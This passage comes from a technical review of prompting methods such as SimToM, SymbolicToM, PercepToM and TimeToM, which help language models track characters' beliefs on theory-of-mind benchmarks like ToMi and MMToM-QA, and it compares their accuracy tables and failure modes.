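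| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 34.0 | 77.5 | 56.25 | 95.5 |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 70.5 | 92.75 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 25.5 | 90.75 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 74.25 | 61.75 | 93.25 | 97.75 |
| GPT-4, SimToM | 87.75 | 81.75 | 92.0 | 98.0 |

The largest gain was GPT-4's on ToMi. Answering directly, it got only 2 per cent of the first-order false-belief questions right, meaning it gave the object's real location almost every time. With SimToM it got 95 per cent right. On BigToM, GPT-4 did no better with SimToM than with chain-of-thought prompting, but it had little room to improve. GPT-4 also helped write BigToM, which Wilf and colleagues mention as a possible confounder.

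The gains look smaller when true-belief scores are included. A model can improve on false-belief questions just by choosing the object's old location more often, but it will then do worse when the character did see the move. Something like this may have happened with Llama 2 7B on BigToM, where SimToM raised its false-belief score from 47.5 to 70.5 per cent but lowered its true-belief score from 59.75 to 44.0 per cent. On ToMi, SimToM raised the average of GPT-3.5's two scores by only about five points over direct answering.

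The three rules in the ToMi prompt also complicate the comparison. Wilf and colleagues added them to the ordinary prompts as a control and concluded that the rules had not inflated SimToM's advantage. That is reasonable for direct answers, where the rules raised GPT-3.5's false-belief score only from 67.25 to 71.5. But with chain-of-thought prompting, they raised it from 34.0 to 78.75, close to SimToM's 81.0, so they account for most of SimToM's 47-point lead on false-belief questions. Over all ToMi questions, SimToM still led by about six points because the rules made chain-of-thought answers much worse on true beliefs.

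### Where the errors come from

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wilf and colleagues changed them one at a time, using GPT-3.5 throughout. These are the false-belief scores:

| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| Both steps in a single prompt | 58.75 | 50.75 |
| Two prompts, with step-by-step reasoning in place of filtering | 31.75 | 37.25 |
| Domain-specific filtering | 85.5 | 90.5 |
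| Filtering by people | 96 | 96 |

With both steps in one prompt, the model often went back to describing the real state of the world. Using two prompts was not enough either, since a version that reasoned in the first and answered in the second did worse on both tests than direct answering. For domain-specific filtering, Wilf and colleagues tailored the first prompt to each test and added worked examples of correctly filtered stories.

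In the last version, four paid annotators filtered the stories without seeing the questions, and GPT-3.5 answered from their selections. Its errors fell by about four-fifths on each test. Since the same model answered the questions, SimToM was evidently limited mainly by its first step, deciding what the character knows.

That conclusion applies to false beliefs. GPT-3.5 answered only 82 per cent of all ToMi questions correctly when humans filtered the stories. Some of these questions are about where an object really is or was at the start, and GPT-3.5 had answered all of those correctly when it filtered the stories itself. If it also did so with human filtering, it must have answered only about 59 per cent of the true-belief questions correctly, even though the stories were well filtered.

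### Perceiving and believing (PercepToM)

Inferring what a character believes requires inferring what they perceived and what they would believe as a result. Jung, Kim and colleagues (*Perceptions to Beliefs*, 2024) tested these two inferences separately. For 600 ToMi questions, they labelled every sentence of the stories with the characters who perceived it. They did the same for FANToM, a test based on conversations that people leave and rejoin.

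When eight models from 2023 and 2024 had to produce the labels themselves, they averaged 78 per cent on ToMi and 93 per cent on FANToM. For the second inference, the models received the correct labels with the story and had to answer the belief questions. This should have made the questions easy, but some models did worse than with no labels at all. The table gives their accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions in per cent:

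| Model | Story alone | Story with correct labels | Only the sentences the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |

The last two columns use the same correct labels. The main difference is that for the last column, a program used the labels to delete the sentences the character missed. The models could answer from the remaining sentences, but they could not ignore the missed ones when the story included them. Jung and colleagues compare this weakness to what psychologists call poor inhibitory control, or difficulty suppressing a response to something irrelevant.

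Their method, PercepToM, therefore uses a program to delete sentences. The language model labels each sentence with the characters who perceive it, the program keeps only the sentences labelled with the relevant character's name, and the model answers using those sentences. With PercepToM, GPT-4 Turbo answered every false-belief question on ToMi correctly, compared with 87.3 per cent using SimToM.

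This seems to conflict with Wilf and colleagues' finding that deciding what a character knows is the hard part. One explanation is that SimToM's first prompt requires the model both to judge what the character perceived and to leave the rest out of the rewritten story, and that the models are worse at the second task. The models also differed in how well they labelled perceivers. GPT-3.5, which Wilf and colleagues used to reach their finding, was among the weakest, scoring 58.5 per cent on ToMi's false-belief stories, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0.

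On FANToM, Jung and colleagues gave a model credit only if it correctly answered five kinds of question about the same piece of information. In the false-belief conversations, PercepToM raised GPT-4o's score from 1.7 to 56.6 per cent. Replacing the model's own labels of who heard what with the correct ones raised the score only to 57.1 per cent, so most of the remaining failures in these conversations must have a cause other than mistakes in those labels.

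Jung and colleagues also criticise SimToM's prompts for being tailored to ToMi and BigToM. In their comparison on ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 45.0 per cent with SimToM, half its unaided score. Yet in *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured 88.1 per cent for the same model and method on the questions Wilf and colleagues had used. Small differences in a test or a prompt can evidently affect scores more than the choice of method does.

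### When the filter makes a mistake

Jeon and Lee examined how GPT-3.5, prompted with SimToM, filtered the stories for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. The model kept an event the character did not know about in 18 per cent of the questions and removed one the character did know about in 30 per cent.

In one story, Liam is in the front yard, where there is a radish in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The filtered story should include the crate, but GPT-3.5 kept only the sentences in which Liam arrives and leaves. In the second step, GPT-3.5 had to say whether Liam would look in the crate or the bottle. The filtered story gave no basis for either answer, and GPT-3.5 chose the bottle. The second step doesn't include the original story, so it cannot correct an omission like this.

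Jeon and Lee instead leave the story whole and have the model write down what the character does and does not know before it answers. With GPT-3.5, this scored 58.1 per cent on FANToM's false-belief questions, compared with 27.0 for SimToM and 49.1 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The score fell to 34.6 when they added a step, after the model had written its explanation, that deleted the events the character did not know about.

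Jung and colleagues had found that models could not ignore unseen events even with correct labels. Jeon and Lee's models could, and the difference may come from the wording. A label lists who perceived an event, so the model has to infer from the absence of Liam's name that he doesn't know about the move. Jeon and Lee's method produces a statement that says so explicitly. When they inserted such statements into the stories themselves, models answered many more false-belief questions correctly and did no worse on true-belief questions.

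### What even a perfect filter leaves undone

Filtering corresponds to one factor in the longer version of Bayes' rule, P(oₜ | sₜ), which describes what the agent observes. SimToM reduces this factor to a yes-or-no judgment about whether the agent observed each event. It has no separate step for how the agent revises its beliefs or for the agent's policy, so it leaves both to the model when it answers.

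Without a policy, the method cannot treat an action as evidence. To filter the story of Mei, the pearl diver, the model has to decide whether she saw the octopus open the empty oyster. If it keeps that event, it will answer the second prompt by saying that she expects no pearl, and if it removes the event, it will say that she expects one. The first step therefore determines the answer before the model considers why she dived. Wilf and colleagues left such backward questions out of their experiments to keep BigToM close to the structure of ToMi. The household searches in MMToM-QA raise the same problem, since a filter could hide what is really in the microwave but would not explain why Elizabeth is about to open it.

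What a person perceives also doesn't fully determine what they believe. Suppose Liam comes back, finds the crate empty and hears from Owen that the radish is in the bottle. A correct filter keeps all of this, but whether Liam now believes the radish is in the bottle depends on how much he trusts Owen. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests this further step of judging whether a new cue is strong enough to change a character's mind.

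Filtering also assumes a narrator who knows more than the characters. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) notes that the method applies only to stories in which the state of the world changes. Wilf and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried SimToM on 30 questions from CosmosQA, a test based on real-world writing such as blog posts. In one, a blogger wonders why someone has not replied to a message. The story contained nothing to filter out, so GPT-3.5 made up a perspective in which that person might have been busy with schoolwork. That guess was right, but in other cases the model invented details that led it to a wrong answer, and once it invented the whole premise.

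### Newer models and beliefs about beliefs

Researchers still use SimToM for comparison, including Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, compared it with chain-of-thought prompting on four recent models. Each cell gives the accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, then with SimToM, in per cent:

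| Model | BigToM | HiToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0, 99.0 | 77.8, 89.8 | 88.0, 93.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8, 98.0 | 92.3, 91.3 | 83.0, 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3, 94.8 | 90.5, 90.8 | 81.5, 86.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93.3, 88.0 | 76.0, 83.8 | 68.8, 75.3 |

On BigToM, filtering no longer helps any of these models, and it lowers Gemma 4's score by five points. It helps all four on FANToM, where it had lowered GPT-3.5's score. On HiToM, which includes questions about up to fourth-order beliefs, filtering raises two models' scores and barely changes the other two.

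Higher-order questions need more than one filter. Wilf and colleagues' program took the character's name from a fixed position in each ToMi question, so it filtered the story only for Anne when the question was what Anne thinks Sally believes. *Decompose-ToM* (2025) applies one character's filter inside another's, and the model judges whether the character is aware of each statement.

Lei and colleagues go further with their own method, RecToM. After each event, it records the state of the world as a set of facts. To build Anne's version of the story, it carries the last state she knew forward through events she misses and updates it when she learns something new. It then builds Sally's version from Anne's instead of from the original story. With GPT-5.4, RecToM answered every HiToM question correctly.

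They also tested a version that kept the nested perspectives but replaced the recorded states with lists of the events each character had observed, which is essentially repeated filtering. GPT-5.4's score fell to 93.0 per cent, and Gemma 4's fell from 99.5 to 88.3. The models had to work out each character's current belief from the list of events, and sometimes got it wrong.

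## Keeping a graph of each character's beliefs (SymbolicToM)

The idea of storing what each character currently believes, as RecToM does, slightly predates SimToM's filter. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced SymbolicToM, a program that keeps graphs of what each character believes and what each character thinks every other character believes. It uses language models for some steps and for the final answer, but doesn't train any of them on the task.

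### One graph for each chain of characters

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes represent people, objects, containers and rooms, and each edge represents a fact. An edge labelled "is in" from "celery" to "basket" means the same as In(celery, basket).

SymbolicToM keeps one graph of the true world and one for every chain of characters, up to a depth the user chooses. Bob's graph contains what Bob believes, and the Bob–Alice graph contains what Bob thinks Alice believes.

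Sclar and colleagues treat what Bob thinks Bob thinks as what Bob thinks, so Bob's own graph is also the Bob–Bob graph. This lets every chain have the same length. With n characters and depth m, any of the n characters can fill each of the m positions, which makes nᵐ graphs. Three characters at depth two need nine graphs, three for their own beliefs and six for their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Depth three needs 27 and depth four needs 81, so memory grows exponentially with depth. Sclar and colleagues used depth two throughout. They also point out that, if memory is limited, a program could read the question first and build only the graphs it needs.

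### Updating the graphs

The program reads the story one sentence at a time. For "Bob then moves the celery to the box", it updates the true world in four steps:

1. **Find contradicted facts.** A classifier compares the sentence with every edge in the graph and flags In(celery, basket).
2. **Add the new fact.** GPT-3 describes the result of the action, "The celery is in the box", and an extraction tool turns this into an edge.
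3. **Find the witnesses.** These are all the characters whom some path of edges connects to the new fact. The celery is in the box, the box is in the room and Bob is in the room, so Bob is a witness.
4. **Delete the contradicted facts.** This step comes last so that the program finds the witnesses before it removes any edges that connect them to the event.

The program then updates only the belief graphs in which every character in the chain is a witness. It adds the new fact and everything else in the part of the world the witnesses are connected to, because someone who enters a room learns what is there even if the story doesn't say so. Finally, it deletes outdated beliefs, which Sclar and colleagues define as those missing from that part of the world. Taken literally, this rule would make characters forget one room when they enter another. ToMi's characters often change rooms and SymbolicToM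 still answers most questions about them correctly, so the program presumably deletes less than that.

Sclar and colleagues' example has two people, Alice and Bob, and two containers, a basket and a box, all in one room. Alice puts celery in the basket and goes out, and Bob moves it to the box while she is away. The table shows where each graph places the celery:

| After this event | True world | Bob | Alice | Bob–Alice | Alice–Bob |
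|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the celery in the basket | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Alice leaves | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Bob moves the celery | box | box | basket | basket | basket |

Alice and Bob both witness the first event, so all the graphs include it. Only Bob witnesses the last one, so his is the only belief graph that changes. The first-order question is where Bob will search for the celery, and his graph gives the box. The second-order question is where Bob thinks Alice will look when she returns, and the Bob–Alice graph gives the basket. In May 2023, both ChatGPT and GPT-3 Davinci answered "the box" to the second-order question.

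Under this update rule, the Bob–Alice and Alice–Bob graphs change at the same moments and in the same way, so the order of the names in a chain makes no difference. This works if people who see an event also see each other. But suppose Alice watches through the keyhole as Bob moves the celery. She now knows that he believes it is in the box, while he thinks she still believes it is in the basket. SymbolicToM cannot represent both of these beliefs.

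### What the language model has to do

Each edge is stored with the sentence it came from. To answer a question, the program selects the right graph, collects its sentences in their original order and removes the characters from the question, which turns it into a plain question about the world. "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?" becomes "Where is the celery?" A last filter keeps only facts about things the question mentions. The language model then answers the simplified question using the fact that Alice put the celery in the basket.

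SymbolicToM leaves the language model so little to do that the choice of model should hardly matter. Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and all five scored 97.7 per cent on ToMi's false-belief questions. The remaining errors therefore probably came from the graphs.

With SymbolicToM, the five models scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent on true-belief questions. GPT-4o scored only 66.0 per cent using PercepToM with the correct perceiver labels. Jung and colleagues suspect that SymbolicToM's rewording of the questions explains this difference, since the question in PercepToM is still where a character will look.

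### Results on ToMi in 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested nine models on six types of ToMi question, with 100 questions of each type. Besides beliefs, ToMi asks where the object really is and where it was at the start. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without SymbolicToM, then with it:

| Model | First-order, true | First-order, false | Second-order, true | Second-order, false | Reality | Memory |
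|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 75, 96 | 25, 96 | 14, 93 | 26, 90 | 86, 77 | 98, 98 |
| GPT-4 | 83, 98 | 73, 94 | 36, 98 | 64, 89 | 100, 94 | 100, 100 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 84, 98 | 67, 95 | 76, 100 | 39, 90 | 63, 13 | 100, 100 |
| LLaMA-13B | 60, 82 | 67, 86 | 53, 70 | 77, 62 | 48, 87 | 90, 100 |

GPT-3 Davinci's average rose from 54 to 92 per cent. Its scores rose on both true and false beliefs, so it was not just choosing the object's old location more often. Such a shift may explain some of SimToM's gains.

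The last filter caused some of the losses. Without it, LLaMA-13B scored 96 instead of 62 on second-order false beliefs, and GPT-4 averaged 99.5 instead of 95.5 over all six types. But the filter helped some weaker models, adding 15 points to LLaMA-7B's average. Flan-T5-XXL's sharp drop on reality questions is also partly due to SymbolicToM's shortened stories, which often mention only one container. In such stories, this model tends to name the room instead of the container, which ToMi counts as wrong.

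### Altered stories

A smaller version of GPT-3, Curie, averaged 98.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 6,000 ToMi examples, without any graphs. To find out whether it had learned to track beliefs or had only learned ToMi's plots, Sclar and colleagues rearranged ToMi's sentences into three new plots, with 100 stories for each:

- **Two rooms:** two false-belief stories about the same pair of people, one after the other, with different objects.
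- **Three characters:** one person leaves before the object moves, a second leaves after the first move, and a third then moves it again alone.
- **Four containers:** one person moves an object and leaves just after another arrives, who then moves it twice more.

The cells again give accuracy without SymbolicToM, then with it:

| Model | Two rooms | Three characters | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|
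| GPT-4 | 58, 100 | 62, 100 | 97, 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1, 100 | 0, 100 | 48, 99 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 20, 92 | 25, 91 | 39, 90 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 86, 76 | 51, 96 | 68, 100 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie | 51 | 68 | 32 |

The fine-tuned model had evidently learned ToMi's plots. GPT-3.5's gains of 99 points are less impressive than they look, because without SymbolicToM it often responded that the story did not contain the information instead of giving an answer.

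Flan-T5-XL did worse with SymbolicToM on the two-room stories, and Sclar and colleagues do not explain why. The last filter may be the cause, since it lowered the same model's false-belief scores on ToMi by 14 points. The model's high score without SymbolicToM may also have little to do with belief tracking. The right answer in the two-room stories is always the container where the object started, so a model that tends to pick the first location mentioned would do well.

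The three-character plot shows why separate graphs are useful. Suppose an apple is in a basket when Ben leaves. Ann moves it to a box while Cal watches, and then she leaves too. Cal moves it to a drawer. The nine graphs place the apple as follows:

| | Ann believes | Ben believes | Cal believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann thinks** | box | basket | box |
| **Ben thinks** | basket | basket | basket |
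| **Cal thinks** | box | basket | drawer |

Sclar and colleagues also asked third-order questions about these stories, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann will look. GPT-4 answered 26 per cent correctly without SymbolicToM and 100 per cent with it, although the graphs still went only to depth two. The researchers suggest that a second-order graph already hides the parts of the story that would mislead the model. The update rule supports this, because the example question involves only Ann and Ben, and a third-order graph would therefore contain the same facts as the Ann–Ben graph.

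### Other wordings

ToMi has only six types of sentence, each with fixed wording. For a test called ParaphrasedToMi, Sclar and colleagues had GPT-3 reword the sentences and removed the incorrect versions by hand. A character might slither into a room, or a box be "safeguarding" an apple. The fine-tuned GPT-3 lost 40 points on false-belief questions, and Textual Time Travel, an earlier model trained for this kind of task, lost 54 points on average.

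SymbolicToM also lost a good deal of accuracy on the new wordings, where its tools made more mistakes, though it still improved most models' answers to belief questions. If the classifier misses a contradiction, the celery's old location stays in the graph next to the new one. If the extraction tool parses a sentence incorrectly, the new location may never enter the graph. Some language models were worse at describing the result of an action, so Sclar and colleagues used GPT-3 for that step whichever model answered the question.

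ParaphrasedToMi remained difficult for later models that worked without graphs. In Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, GPT-4o scored 38.5 per cent on the dataset's false-belief questions and 80.5 on its true-belief ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 99.5 on the false-belief questions but only 28.5 on the true-belief ones. A model would get scores like o3-mini's if it nearly always chose the object's old location, whatever the character had seen.

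Some small models still do poorly even on the original wording when they must answer immediately. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) had models answer 254 ToMi questions by returning only the label of an option. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 70.9 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59.1, both below the 72.4 of a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. Larger reasoning models do much better on simple false-belief stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models were asked how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100 per cent to the container that matched the character's belief, at every effort setting.

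### Flaws in ToMi

Some of ToMi's answers are open to dispute. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. ToMi's answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket, because he was away when Oliver moved it.

The story doesn't include the containers' locations. Sclar and colleagues showed it to 20 people, with either a hat moved to a box or an apple moved to a pantry. ToMi's label matched 80 per cent of answers about the hat but only 20 per cent of those about the apple, because a pantry is probably in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen Oliver put the apple away. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and the people who disagreed with the label were reasoning sensibly.

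Sclar and colleagues therefore added a sentence after each mention of a container to say which room it was in. They also corrected some second-order questions that earlier researchers had found mislabelled. For SimToM, Wilf and colleagues used a version of ToMi with similar corrections, and Jung and colleagues used Sclar and colleagues' version.

The added sentences also help SymbolicToM, because no path in its graph connects the celery in the basket to anyone in the room until the story says where the basket is. When Jung and colleagues used SymbolicToM to label who perceived each sentence, it listed no witnesses for sentences such as "The slacks is in the pantry" until the next sentence gave the pantry's location. They had to correct these labels by hand.

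Making the stories clearer does not make their plots less predictable. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examines eight theory-of-mind datasets and finds shortcuts in four, including ToMi. On these four, shortcuts that involve no theory of mind score over 10 per cent higher than GPT-4o.

### What the method assumes

SymbolicToM processes sentences in the order they appear, so a flashback would update the graphs at the wrong time. Sclar and colleagues suggest that another model could first work out when each event happened.

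SymbolicToM also assumes that everyone in a place witnesses everything that happens there. This suits a single room, but as Sclar and colleagues point out, someone in the USA does not see everything that happens in the USA. The assumption can fail even in one room. Jung and colleagues found that for the sentence "Olivia loves the skirt", SymbolicToM listed everyone in the room as a witness, although Olivia had not told anyone.

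Closed containers are a more serious problem. When Alice comes back, the update rule adds everything connected to the room to her graph, including the celery in the box. But if the box is closed, she should still think the celery is in the basket. This error doesn't appear in the example because the question comes before she returns. BIP-ALM distinguishes between open and closed containers, so it would not give Alice the knowledge that the celery is in the box.

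Language models can make the opposite mistake. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 passed first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests. In an altered story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when he returns, but every model failed the questions about this story. On a similar test with transparent containers, GPT-5 got half credit and the other models got none. SymbolicToM's rule would give Adu the right belief, but only because it treats every object in a room as visible.

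Like SimToM, SymbolicToM has no policy, so it doesn't infer goals from actions. When Bob moves the celery, SymbolicToM records the new location but doesn't use the move as evidence of what he wants. It has a separate step for revising beliefs, which SimToM lacks. This graph update takes the place of P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ) in the longer version of Bayes' rule, although each belief is all-or-nothing.

The method's rules are specific to ToMi's format, so applying it to other kinds of text takes work. Jung and colleagues did not try it on FANToM's conversations for this reason. Later comparisons have used simplified versions, such as one for household searches and one by Saxena and colleagues. The latter uses two prompts. The first asks the model to write out a belief tracker, and the second asks it to answer from that tracker.

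### Tracking beliefs by time (TimeToM)

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise SymbolicToM in *TimeToM* for needing a lot of memory and being hard to apply to richer stories. In their method, the language model numbers the sentences as points in time and lists the events each character knows about. The model answers first-order questions from the parts of this list that describe objects.

TimeToM answers higher-order questions using the times when characters were present together. In one story, John is present from time 1 to time 7 and Bob from 1 to 5. The celery is in a basket at time 2, Bob and John see it go into a box at 4, and it moves to a table at 7. To work out where John thinks Bob will look, TimeToM takes the times they share, 1 to 5, and works out where Bob would look given only those events, which is the box. This turns a second-order question into a first-order one without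 a separate graph for each pair. But the shared times are the same whichever name comes first, so TimeToM has the same difficulty as SymbolicToM when Alice watches Bob through the keyhole.

TimeToM raised GPT-4's overall accuracy on ToMi from 66.5 to 96.0 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for SimToM. Most of its advantage over SimToM came from second-order questions, on which TimeToM scored 94.5 per cent and SimToM scored 75.75 per cent.

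Hou and colleagues also tested having the model answer a higher-order question first and then reconsider after seeing the shared-time version. GPT-4 scored 79 per cent with its first answers, 96 when it used the shared-time version directly and 95 when it reconsidered. GPT-3.5 scored 65, 69 and 72 respectively. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes in listing what each character knew, which made the shared times unreliable, so it benefited from comparing against its first answer.

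## Where prompted models lose track of beliefs and goals (MMToM-QA)

SimToM, SymbolicToM and TimeToM all raised scores on ToMi, which asks what a character believes given what they have seen. MMToM-QA, the household test that Jin and colleagues built alongside BIP-ALM, requires the reverse inference. The observer sees someone search an apartment and must infer from the search what they want, or where they think it is. SimToM and SymbolicToM help much less on this test. Prompted models, including some from 2026, fail almost completely on one kind of question.

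### Seven types of question

Half of the 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. Each comes with a clip that stops partway through a search. The text runs to about 1,600 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one), so it is much longer than a ToMi story. There are seven types:

| Type | Questions | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 100 | A woman who wants wine is about to open a fridge with wine in it | She thinks there is wine in the fridge |
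| False belief | 100 | A woman who wants a cupcake is about to open a cabinet with no cupcake in it | She thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet |
| Long-term belief | 100 | A man who wants salmon passes the fridge, searches two cabinets and heads for the dishwasher | He thinks there is no salmon in the fridge |
| Goal, true belief | 75 | A man looks into a fridge with apples in it, closes it and walks to a cabinet with wine in it | He wants wine, not an apple |
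| Goal, false belief | 75 | A man walks to a cabinet with a water glass in it, but the question says he doesn't think there is one there | He wants a cupcake, not a water glass |
| Goal, updated belief | 75 | A woman opens a cabinet with chips in it and closes it again | She wants a condiment bottle, not chips |
| Goal, future actions | 75 | A man walks to a nearby cabinet, on a path that also leads to a dishwasher with a bowl in it | He wants the bowl, not a wine glass |

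In the main test, a planner produces each search by choosing a simulated person's actions, given an apartment, a starting point and a goal. A second program, which Jin and colleagues call an ideal observer, then follows the search step by step with a list of possible goals and beliefs. It removes beliefs that conflict with what the person has seen. For each remaining pair of goal and belief, it simulates what someone with that pair would have done, and removes the pair if those actions don't match the ones the planner chose. The right answer to a question is a hypothesis still on the list, and the wrong answer is one the program has removed.

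The right answer is therefore the one that better explains the behaviour, whether or not it is true. The belief questions only suppose a goal ("if she has been trying to get a cupcake"), so the simulated person may be looking for something else.

To check the questions, Jin and colleagues showed 120 of them to 180 people and collected five answers to each question in each condition. With both video and text, people chose the answer marked correct 93.0 per cent of the time, and a majority chose it on every question. They scored 82.5 per cent with only the text and 68.9 with only the video. Without the video, accuracy fell more on questions about goals (from 88.5 to 74.0 per cent) than on questions about beliefs (from 97.5 to 91.0).

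### Answering from the real contents

The table gives the text-only results from 2024 as percentages, where guessing would score 50. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version, which also answered the questions for SimToM and SymbolicToM. BIP-ALM, which scores how likely the person's actions are under each answer, used its two small fine-tuned models.

| Type | People | GPT-4 | SimToM | SymbolicToM | BIP-ALM, GPT-J | BIP-ALM, LLaMA 2 |
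|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 96.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| False belief | 95.8 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Long-term belief | 81.3 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Goal, true belief | 85.8 | 48.0 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 54.7 |
| Goal, false belief | 76.7 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Goal, updated belief | 65.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 50.7 |
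| Goal, future actions | 68.3 | 42.7 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Overall | 82.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 70.5 |

In each question, the person is about to open a container, which holds the object in the true-belief questions but not in the false-belief ones. The right answer to both types is that the person thinks the object is there. A program that used no information about the person and only looked up what the container held would score 100 per cent on true beliefs and 0 on false ones. GPT-4 scored 97 and 12 per cent. Its average of 54.5 per cent was barely better than guessing, although 97 per cent on its own would look like human performance. GPT-3.5 had the same pattern, with 81 and 11 per cent.

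This looks like the mistake of a child who says that Sally will search the box, but here nobody has moved the cupcake, and the story never says what the woman believes or what she saw in the cabinet. The only sign that she expects a cupcake there is that she is about to open the door.

SimToM's filter should remove the contents of a closed cabinet, because the person hasn't seen them. Yet SimToM raised GPT-4's score on false beliefs by only three points. GPT-4 may have left the contents in the filtered text, or it may have removed them but still not taken the woman's movement toward the cabinet as a sign of what she expected to find.

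SymbolicToM's 61 per cent on false beliefs is a much larger gain, but Jin and colleagues tested only a reduced version of the program that Sclar and colleagues built. Because each video shows only one person and the questions involve no beliefs about beliefs, they used just a filter that keeps the sentences mentioning the objects in the question. This filter happens to suit false-belief questions. If the woman who wants a cupcake is about to open a cabinet that holds chips, a remote control and wine, the filter deletes the sentence about the cabinet because it doesn't mention cupcakes. That removes the fact that misled GPT-4. If the cabinet did hold a cupcake, the sentence would stay and point to the right answer. The gain on false beliefs may therefore come from this side effect rather than from tracking beliefs.

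The full SymbolicToM might not do better, because its update rule doesn't account for closed doors. It would indicate to the model that the woman already knows the cabinet has no cupcake.

### Opening a container and closing it again

GPT-4 answered 2 of the 75 updated-belief questions correctly, with or without SimToM, and none with SymbolicToM. Guessing would have got about 37 right, so something consistently led the model to the wrong answer.

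Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 treats only the objects in the container a person opens as possible goals. That would be sensible while the woman in the example is still walking to the cabinet, but once she closes the door with the chips still inside, they become the less likely goal, as the plate did when Karen closed the oven.

The reduced SymbolicToM cannot help here. One of the two possible goals is in the container, so the filter keeps the sentence with that information, which makes the wrong answer attractive.

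These questions are hard partly because the text is ambiguous. It describes the person opening and closing the cabinet, and readers have to notice that she took nothing. People scored 65.0 per cent from the text alone and 83.3 per cent when they could also watch the video. But ambiguity alone would push scores towards 50 per cent, and GPT-4's were close to 0. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, also received eight frames from each video and still answered only 3 of the 75 questions correctly.

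### Worked examples and written reasoning

Jin and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 one or two worked examples, and asking it to reason step by step. These are its text-only scores in per cent:

| Type | No examples | One example | Two examples | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| False belief | 12.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Long-term belief | 77.0 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 82.0 |
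| Goal, true belief | 48.0 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 49.3 |
| Goal, false belief | 42.7 | 49.3 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Goal, updated belief | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Goal, future actions | 42.7 | 54.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Overall | 48.0 | 58.5 | 66.2 | 44.7 |

Including two examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's overall score to 66.2 per cent, above the 63.0 it reached with SymbolicToM. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered GPT-4's overall score. Jin and colleagues conclude that no setting helped a model consistently across all question types. The updated-belief results support this, although the gain from examples is larger than their conclusion suggests.

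Part of the gain may come from a simple rule that a model could pick up from a single example. In "goal, false belief" questions, the question says that the person doesn't think a certain object is in the container ahead, and the right answer is always the other object. GPT-4 scored 100 per cent on these questions with two examples and 5.3 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, while one example lowered GPT-3.5's score from 16.0 to 2.7 per cent. Swings that large suggest the models were following this rule or its opposite, depending on the prompt.

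Larger size and extra training did not bring the open models clearly above chance either. LLaMA 2 scored 50.3 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 48.5 with 13 billion. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Video-LLaMA 2, which takes video input, on 7,088 examples of describing the simulated apartments and what people did in them. Its score with video and text rose from 40.2 to 47.5 per cent.

### What newer models get right

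By 2026, the strongest models had largely stopped answering belief questions based on what was actually in the container, but they still had trouble with goals. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, without any special method, scored 98.00 per cent on the belief questions and 49.67 per cent on the goal questions. GPT-4o, from 2024, had scored 55.67 and 32.33 per cent.

They also give results by type for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table compares these with Jin and colleagues' scores for people and GPT-4V, all in the version of the test that combines video and text:

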